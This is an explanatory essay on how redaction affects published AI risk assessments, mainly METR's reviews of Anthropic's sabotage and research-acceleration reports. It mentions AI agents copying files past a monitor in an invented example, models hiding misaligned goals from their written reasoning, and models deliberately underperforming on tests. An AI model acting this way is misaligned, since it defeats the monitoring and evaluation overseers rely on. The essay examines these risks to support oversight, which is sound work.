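# Redaction and the Credibility of Published AI Risk Assessments

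## How a risk finding comes to be published with evidence missing

AI developers and outside evaluators publish assessments of how dangerous particular AI systems are, but the developer may remove some of the evidence before publication, leaving readers to learn that a risk is low without seeing why. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". An outside reviewer agreed, relying partly on an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, but that estimate is missing from the public text.

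*Redaction* is the removal of text, figures or data from a document before publication, whether or not the gap is marked. The *information holder* is the company or agency that supplied the evidence and can ask for its removal. The *assessor* is the person or body that examines the evidence and states a finding about risk. Outsiders cannot read a company's internal test logs or watch it train a model, so an assessor who wants that evidence has to get it from the company, on terms the company accepts.

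### Risk reports and METR

A *risk report* is a document in which a developer argues, from its own evidence, how much danger its models pose. Unlike a system card, the collection of test results that usually accompanies a new model, it commits the developer to a conclusion and to the claims that support it. Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The report examined nine ways a model might commit serious sabotage and relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

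The outside reviewer was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. A company therefore has little financial influence over METR, but it can influence what METR gets to see in its next review.

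METR sometimes critiques a risk report that a developer has written, as in its November 2026 review of the risks from automated research at Anthropic. In these cases the developer cuts its own text, and METR can comment on the cuts. At other times METR runs its own tests and writes its own report, and the developer needs a right to cut METR's text, which it gets by contract.

### The steps of a redaction negotiation

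In a *redaction negotiation*, the information holder and the report's author settle what to remove, reword or keep. The access agreement, which both sides sign before anyone knows the test results, largely fixes the terms of this negotiation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from such agreements. An evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication only if it first submits the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". This is *publication review*, the information holder's right to read a report before release and require changes or veto it. The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using such a model. An evaluator's own measurements of an early version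 can therefore be confidential even if nobody at OpenAI told the evaluator anything. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except those covering trade secrets. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so readers depend on OpenAI to publish them.

Next, the assessor sees the evidence and forms a view. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this stage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an unredacted internal review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to rule that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist", a questionnaire about the assumptions METR expected its judgment to depend on. In written follow-ups and calls, METR asked, among other things, how Anthropic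 had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist questions but could not publish the answers.

The assessor or an authority sees the full report, called the *private version*, while everyone else can read only the *public version*. Anthropic gave METR both, with its proposed removals already made in the public version. These removals covered technical details of how the company filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research.

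Then came METR's comments. Anthropic had asked it to judge the removals on four points:

- their general nature and scope;
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons;
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency;
- whether any of them was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR thought the removals were reasonable on balance, but that the public draft gave readers too little on how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, or between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended adding a summary, and Anthropic did. In the final report, Anthropic discloses that it had shared with METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (how much computation the same performance would have taken with a fixed set of algorithms), and gives some details of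 how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. *Replacement text* is a summary or vaguer wording put in place of a removed passage. Readers of this replacement text can learn what sort of evidence there was and who saw it, but not the estimate itself.

A *redaction statement* is a published note on whether anyone removed material, who did so, why, and whether the removal affected the conclusions. These statements vary in detail. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, answered a question on the forum LessWrong by listing what had been removed: details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions. The list is more useful than a bare assurance because readers can consider whether missing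 reasoning extracts might matter.

An *attestation* is a statement by someone who saw the private version of a report that the public version represents it fairly. METR attested in 2025 that Anthropic had marked every removal where it occurred. The claim is modest, but readers cannot check it themselves, and the attestation lets them treat the unmarked pages as complete.

A risk report may be revised after it is published. METR (2026) released its original review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report together with an updated review. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines METR had been shown, though perhaps in different words, and promised a further review if the revision included changes that materially affected its opinions. An attestation therefore applies to only one version of a report, and readers need to check which version that is. Evidence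 withheld from one report can also inform a finding about another. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew in part on material METR had seen while reviewing Anthropic's earlier sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including a private version of that report with five passages withheld from the public.

Informal corrections are unlikely after a report is published. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and tells staff to base any comment about a developer on public information only. It also warns them against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because a denial reveals information too. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that wants companies to keep trusting it, but they mean that the published redaction statement is probably the only information readers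 will ever get about what was removed.

### What a redaction can touch

Removing a paragraph may affect the conclusion, the evidence, the reasoning that links them, or the stated uncertainty, and the harm to the reader differs in each case.

Assessors are most open about protecting their conclusions from changes during publication review. In a survey answer about METR's work, OpenAI quoted METR's note on that review: "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone". This assurance is useful, but it leaves open whether readers can still see the evidence for those conclusions.

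The familiar kind of missing evidence is a number under a black bar, which shows readers that something was removed and roughly where. Missing reasoning is harder to notice. A report may include every test result but lack the sentence explaining which of them mattered, so readers can't tell which result would overturn the conclusion if it were wrong. This explanation can be missing even when nothing has been redacted. For example, METR complained in 2025 that Anthropic's report did not make clear enough which evidence was critical.

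Readers are least likely to notice an omission when what's missing is a statement of uncertainty. If someone deletes "we could not verify this", the sentence before it still reads well. Such statements help convey the assessor's *confidence level*, which is how good the assessor says the evidence behind a judgment is, as distinct from how probable the judgment is. An assessor can think an event very unlikely but have low confidence in that opinion because it depends on a few tests or on an unchecked claim by the company.

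An invented example puts these together. An evaluator tests whether a company's monitoring software would notice an AI agent secretly copying files, and writes in the private version:

> We judge it unlikely that an agent could copy files out unnoticed. The monitor caught 38 of 40 attempts. Both misses went through a shared test server that the monitor does not cover. The company tells us that only 1 agent in 200 can reach that server. We could not check this figure, and our confidence is low.

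The company objects that this points attackers to an unguarded server. The public version becomes:

> We judge it unlikely that an agent could copy files out unnoticed. The monitor performed well in our tests.

The public version repeats the conclusion word for word and contains nothing false, but it omits that the judgment was made with low confidence and depended on few agents being able to reach the server. If the company gives every agent access to the server six months later, the finding will no longer be supported, and only the people who read the private version will know.

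The security objection was fair, but it justified removing much less than the company did. The evaluator could have written that the monitor missed attempts by one route, that the finding relied on an unchecked company figure for how few agents could use that route, and that confidence was low. That would have given readers nearly everything that matters while revealing very little to an attacker.

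The removal in the invented example is a *material redaction*, meaning that its content affected the assessor's conclusion or would change a careful reader's view of that conclusion. The definition includes the second condition because a narrower test can miss relevant evidence. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR whether any removal was material to METR's *disagreements* with the report. Read strictly, that question excludes evidence that had helped persuade METR to agree. METR answered the broader question anyway, naming the compute estimates and the details of the differences between models as the only removals material to its assessment of the report's claims.

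### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic said it made its 2025 removals to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fell under one or the other. Developers and other information holders also cite security, privacy and the protection of sources. All five are legitimate reasons, but each can also be used as a pretext for withholding information that would make the holder look careless or wrong and harm nobody else.

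Preventing misuse is the strongest reason to withhold evidence when the evidence itself would help someone cause harm, such as a model's working instructions for making a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, warns that companies may cite "infohazards", or information that is dangerous to spread, to limit transparency in the areas where the stakes are highest. A company can usually disclose how often its model gave dangerous answers without releasing the answers themselves, but that rate is what would embarrass it.

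Security is a good reason for a company to keep quiet about a gap in its monitoring until it has closed the gap, but a much weaker reason to hide that it left the gap open for a year. Trade secrets are the easiest category to stretch, because nearly any detail of how a company builds models could help a competitor, including the fact that it skipped a test. OpenAI's contract excerpts extend confidentiality to any information about its business, products, technology or research that an evaluator obtains through the work.

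Redacting for privacy protects users whose conversations appear in test data and employees who gave interviews, but it can also hide which executive overrode a warning. Anonymity protects employees who could lose their jobs for what they tell an assessor. It can also hide that the only source for a reassuring claim was the manager responsible for the safeguard.

Embarrassment is hard to identify as the motive for a redaction because it usually coincides with an accepted reason. A failed safeguard is both a security detail and an embarrassment, so an assessor who asks only whether a removal fits an accepted category will nearly always find that it does. The assessor can learn more by asking whether a shorter or vaguer statement would still cause the harm. If it would not, the stated reason justifies replacing the text but not leaving a blank. The Future of Life Institute points out that developers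 have a standing motive to choose the blank, since they control both the design and the disclosure of their dangerous-capability tests, and alarming results can mean costly delays to a release.

### The range of publication terms

How much an assessor can resist redaction depends on the access agreement. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which publication arrangements had applied to their outside evaluators, and let them choose more than one. It offered the same options again for the 2026 index.

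| Arrangement | 2025 answers | 2026 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator may publish without approval once the model is out | Zhipu AI, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Evaluator may publish after company review and possible redaction | Zhipu AI, OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Company commits in advance to reproduce an independent report unredacted | Zhipu AI | none |
| Company publishes the report after review and possible redaction | Zhipu AI, OpenAI | OpenAI |
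| Company publishes its own summary of the findings | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Findings remain internal | none | OpenAI |

OpenAI explained in both years that the free publication shown in the top row applies only to tests an evaluator runs independently on the released model, and that results from before release require its approval. The pre-release results are the ones that could still influence a decision to release.

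Only Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, has ticked the survey option committing in advance to an unredacted report. Its answer deserves little weight because it wrote in the same survey that it *intended* to share its model with certain evaluators, whom it preferred not to name, and in 2026 it reported that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. xAI had also reported commissioning none in its 2025 response. Meta used outside testers in 2026 but left the question about publication blank. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index did not return a survey.

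Google DeepMind's only answer in 2026 was that it writes its own summary of the evaluators' findings and has the final say over what goes in. OpenAI also has the final say over its system cards, though it shows evaluators its summaries beforehand so they can check the facts. For a reader, a company-written summary is in one respect worse than a redacted report, because it doesn't show where the company left something out, as a black bar would.

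In 2026, OpenAI answered for the first time that some findings remain internal. It attributed this to the evaluators, citing some tests by the American and British government AI institutes. This is OpenAI's account of what the evaluators wanted, but it is plausible, since a government body may have its own security reasons for keeping findings private.

Evaluators are freest to publish when they have no agreement with the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its evaluation reports by whether the developer took part. Of the fifteen listed, twelve were partnerships. The three with no company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR tested these models after their release, without access to anything the companies had not made public, and no company reviewed the text.

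## METR's 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its opening redaction statement, METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Redactions had mattered much less in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

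If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner, and outsiders will have less time to find problems in one before the company is using the next. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

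### Access and terms

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and studied the company's figures for headcount, benchmark results, training compute and AI use. METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up, forecasts of a future model's metrics, and measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from graded attempts at tasks.

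METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's list fits this account, since it includes benchmark scores for internal models but not the models themselves. Anthropic gave METR free tokens (the units of text by which companies meter model use), and METR used most of them to analyse data. METR therefore took the unreleased models' scores from Anthropic's records and could not produce its own.

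METR took no payment for the work and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it had expected. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

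Anthropic changed the scope of the work once. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know of the change only because METR disclosed it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

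On 15 October, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun a broader arrangement, giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff get company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute or training. Its solution was to show the material to evaluators and have them "share evidence and reasoned conclusions". Three weeks later, METR shared its conclusions but could share only a minority of the evidence it had found most informative.

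The October post also states that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but it acknowledged in the assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

### What METR found

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and wrote that it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

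The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, designed the original to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. A plain average of scores wouldn't work, since old models fail nearly everything on the newest tests while new models get nearly full marks on the oldest. Epoch AI's method instead gives each model a capability $C$, and each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the observed scores under this formula:

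$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, successive one-unit increases in capability raise the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The last increase adds only three percentage points, so near the top of a test a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated capability. This is a problem for METR's estimate because, as METR notes, Anthropic's models are approaching full marks on more and more of the benchmarks.

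METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include.

It also does not allow for different assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark. The last percentage points represent a lot of progress if a few tasks are far harder than the rest, but little if all the tasks are similarly difficult. When METR varied such choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

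The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Understated early scores could have inflated the headline estimate by making the later rise look too steep.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1. METR called the figure a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

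The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that an idea used to take a day or two to program, so staff left some experiments undone, but that with help from AI they now tried many more. Another thought that hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if staff wrote code 12 times faster, research would not speed up as much if they still spent most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

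METR also found that AI could not yet do major work on its own in the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". It foresaw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

### What Anthropic removed

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could discuss the AECI results, the staff's remarks and polls, and the overall estimates. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

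Intermediate measures would presumably show what happens between researchers' daily work and a finished model's benchmark score. Without them, readers have a poll about individual productivity and an index of model capability, with little to connect the two. The public version also gives no figures for how much each stage of training has accelerated, or for how much of that acceleration AI caused.

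The estimates of algorithmic progress may be the most serious loss. Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods, as opposed to increases in computing power. AI assistance should mainly affect algorithmic progress, because AI can help find better methods but cannot by itself add more chips. Comparing when methods began to improve faster with when staff began to rely on AI would provide far better evidence about the cause than a rise in overall scores.

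METR's analysis of bottlenecks is relevant to predicting what happens next, because a bottleneck such as a shortage of compute for experiments could cancel out much of the benefit of having faster researchers. The public version includes METR's conclusion about bottlenecks but omits the details. Anthropic also gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics, but the public version contains no forecasts for future models.

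METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. But it attested that the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, so readers who trust METR need not worry about important gaps that went unmentioned.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the material was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, responded to the assessment in a post on X, which Brinsa cites from the Associated Press. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them by saying that the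 details had commercial value and might help other laboratories speed up.

In 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable on balance. In its 2026 assessment, METR recorded the company's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that they left the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz infers from the assessment that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and takes the AECI results as the part of the argument that METR was allowed to make. He may be right, since METR formed its view after seeing both. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. The team still disagreed after seeing this evidence, so publishing it would probably not have settled the question, though it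 would have let readers see what the disagreement was about.

### What a reader can check

Readers can partly check the benchmark findings, but they have to trust METR on the causes and on what might slow progress down.

| Finding | What is public | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores rising 1.9 times as fast | The trend, including internal models | Check in part |
| 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices | The range and the kinds of choice behind it | Check in part |
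| 1.4 with all developers included | The result and two explanations | Check in part |
| Capability on well-specified tasks improving about twice as fast | The AECI results, without most of the other evidence | Check in part |
| Training compute did not cause the acceleration | METR's conclusion | Trust METR |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | The estimate, staff remarks and polls | Trust METR |
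| No foreseeable bottleneck | METR's conclusion | Trust METR |
| AI not yet contributing autonomously to the most important work | METR's conclusion and staff impressions | Trust METR |

Outsiders cannot test the models that matter most to the benchmark trend. Anyone can run Anthropic's released models and check their scores. Mowshowitz points out that, using those models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Adding the most recent internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card for a Haiku model.

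METR's later work on released models is easier to check because other groups can test the same models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a post published on 20 November, presented tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The results support the general picture of fast-improving research assistants, but they don't show how much faster Anthropic's own research is going. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's October arrangement that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reported from TechCrunch.

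The 80% estimate is much harder to test. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, and she writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate. She shows that the public numbers are at least compatible with one another. Overall capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If methods contribute growth $m$ and compute contributes $c$, then doubling total growth while compute still contributes $c$ requires methods to contribute $2m + c$. That is three times their earlier contribution if the two had contributed equally, and two and a half times if compute had contributed half as much as methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

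Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same experimental compute, researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The result is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. However, the calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so the match cannot show that it did. The match also relies on a poll that METR itself treated as very loose evidence.

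Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reaches a different answer by making a different assumption about compute. He argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. He finds that AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half if research compute grew in proportion to the help from AI. METR's confident statement about training compute does not address this objection, because the compute that trains a finished model is separate from the compute that researchers use to try out ideas.

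Part of this dispute is about which gains in research speed to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its staff faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the effects of that purchase too. But someone who wants to know whether limits on compute would slow research will want to separate the effects of compute from those of AI. METR's reasons for its 80% estimate might show whether it separated them, but readers can't see those reasons.

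In a LessWrong comment, Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) argued that OpenAI's November report on its own research should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI roughly tenfold since July, yet the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. The commenter reasoned that, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, a doubling at Anthropic should be accompanied by a visible speedup at OpenAI. This is weak evidence against METR's conclusion, because fewer but better-chosen experiments could also speed up progress and the companies may organise research differently. Readers could make this comparison properly if they had the same measures from Anthropic.

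Some readers have changed their views on the strength of findings they cannot check. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI that improves AI could set off a self-sustaining acceleration even if compute stayed fixed. One reason for doubt is that some improvements may work only at larger scales of training, so progress would slow if training compute stopped growing. Davidson treats METR's claim of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this concern. That is a reasonable use of expert opinion, but without seeing METR's analysis, Davidson cannot tell whether METR examined this bottleneck or how far ahead it looked.

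The gap also affects how to read Anthropic's own threshold. Cotra concludes from the public assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. Readers can partly check the threshold's speed condition but have to trust METR on its condition about cause. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that this pace may have been unusually slow. Against a faster baseline, current progress could be less than twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, calls it only plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

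### Whether the details would help other developers

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible for the most specific evidence. AI research involves many expensive experiments that lead nowhere, and a competitor could avoid some of them if it knew which stage of training had produced the largest gains. An analysis of bottlenecks could be just as useful, since it might show which obstacles Anthropic had overcome and which were unimportant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anyone who shares that concern also has a safety reason not to publish details that could speed up the process.

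The argument is weaker for evidence that could be made less specific. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had written that it examined four measures, three of which pointed to AI as the main cause and one to hiring. This would be of almost no use to a competitor, but readers would learn that the 80% estimate did not depend on a single source and that some evidence went the other way. Anthropic had already let METR publish that AI has likely doubled the pace of progress at a leading laboratory, which is probably the finding that would interest competitors most.

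Companies also publish similar figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. OpenAI's November report covered its researchers' use of AI, lines of code per contributor and experiments per researcher. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and evidently considered the risk of publishing such numbers acceptable, including one that was not especially flattering.

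Counts of code and experiments measure how busy researchers are but reveal little about which methods worked. These examples therefore make it hard to accept that Anthropic's reason for redacting applies to every measure of research activity. They do not show that the company could safely have published everything, since estimates of algorithmic progress for each stage of training would reveal more. The public cannot see how many of the redacted measures were harmless to publish.

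Harm to Anthropic's competitive position is a reason to keep the details from other developers, but a weak reason not to show them to more people who do not build AI models. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, suggests that the US Congress ask for the full version, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A second group of qualified readers, bound by confidentiality as METR is, could say whether the private evidence supports the 80% estimate without giving competitors anything to copy.

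## METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR assessed research speed itself, but in the risk reports Anthropic argues that its own models pose little danger, and METR comments on that argument after reading the private version. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but became more critical of the support for it.

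| METR's review | What Anthropic had written | Conclusion METR accepted | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | Sabotage risk very low | The model might hide bad goals without any sign in its reasoning |
| March 2026 | Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk very low but not negligible | Anthropic's tests might miss serious misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | February 2026 report, section on automated research | Risk very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
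| 20 October 2026 | August 2026 report, section on misalignment | Risk low | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | August 2026 report, section on automated research | Risk low | The models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

### Four tests of a redaction

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by scope, justification, balance and materiality. METR used the same four criteria in March 2026.

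*Scope* is how much the company removed and on what subjects. METR called the 2025 removals relatively small and named the subjects, which all concerned how Anthropic builds its models and how far its research had progressed. Readers can use this list to judge which claims to treat with care. The removals took away some of the evidence for claims that depend on how two models differ, but probably not for claims that depend on published test results.

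*Justification* is whether the company's public reason for removing text applies to that text. Only someone who has read the text can judge this. If a company labelled a merely embarrassing passage "commercially sensitive", the public could not tell.

The *balance* test weighs the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. A truthfully labeled removal can still fail this test, since a trade secret may also be the only evidence that a model is safe. METR's impression was that publishing any of the removed passages would have had a "marginal or negative" benefit for transparency or safety. Honest reviewers could easily disagree about this because they may value openness differently.

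A redaction is *material* if the removed text bears on the reviewer's view of the report. A material redaction can still be justified, and METR judged the removal of the compute estimates to be both. In such cases, readers need to know that the evidence exists and what it was used for.

Anthropic marked each gap where it occurred, so readers who trust METR's attestation that no gap went unmarked can see which claims have lost some of their support. A general notice at the front of the report would have left readers unsure which pages were affected.

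On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a summary about one step in its argument. The step was that if Opus 4 was trained with only moderately more effective compute than Claude Sonnet 3.7, it was unlikely to be dramatically more capable, and experience with Sonnet 3.7 would be a fair guide to Opus 4. Anthropic first gave METR a little information about how it had estimated the increase in effective compute. It later explained how it converted better training methods into an equivalent amount of compute, and said whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark matched a projection from early in its training.

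METR examined the method behind the compute estimates but took the inputs on trust, and it disclosed in an appendix that it could not directly verify the estimates. This disclosure matters as much as the summary, because a reader who knew only that METR had seen a compute estimate might assume METR had checked it.

METR based its agreement about Opus 4 on the evidence and reasoning in the report, but wrote that its agreement about Opus 4.1 was "based on redacted information shared with us". Because METR made this distinction, readers who distrust the redacted evidence can discount the finding on Opus 4.1 more heavily than the finding on Opus 4.

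### The assurance checklist

Some facts about a model can undermine every other piece of evidence about it. If a developer has trained a model to keep its written reasoning looking innocent, for example, reading that reasoning for signs of a plot is nearly useless. METR's assurance checklist asked Anthropic about facts of this sort. METR published the assumptions it wanted confirmed, among them that:

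- Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability;
- METR knew of every unusual technique that would make the model substantially more capable;
- training had not penalised the model for reasoning openly about deception or other misbehaviour;
- no version of the model, even early in training, had deliberately done badly on tests.

METR asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each assumption and to explain briefly. The answers, including which assumptions the company had confirmed, stayed private.

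METR tried to make it risky for Anthropic to give false answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare what they believed with what Anthropic had written. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's.

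One interview is weak evidence. If one employee in five knew enough to spot a particular false answer, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews would have an 89% chance. The arrangement may still have discouraged lying, since nobody at Anthropic could be sure in advance whom METR would talk to or what that person would reveal.

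The checklist was more useful for exposing a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. Nothing suggests the first answer was dishonest. Interviews might well have missed the error, because employees who shared the mistaken belief would have confirmed it.

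The correction also affected METR's view. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not have hidden a deceptive motive without planning the deception in its written reasoning, where people would have seen it. METR objected that training could teach a model to leave such motives out of its reasoning without any plan. It added that this was especially plausible if training had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that, according to Anthropic's private answers, training had done this to a limited extent. METR considered the objection significant but not serious enough to change the conclusion. Readers learned the substance of one checklist answer from METR's argument, though the answers stayed private.

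More of this information became public later. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic described how it had dealt with the problem. By August 2026, the risk report itself had a section on exposing models' reasoning to pressure from grading, according to Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.
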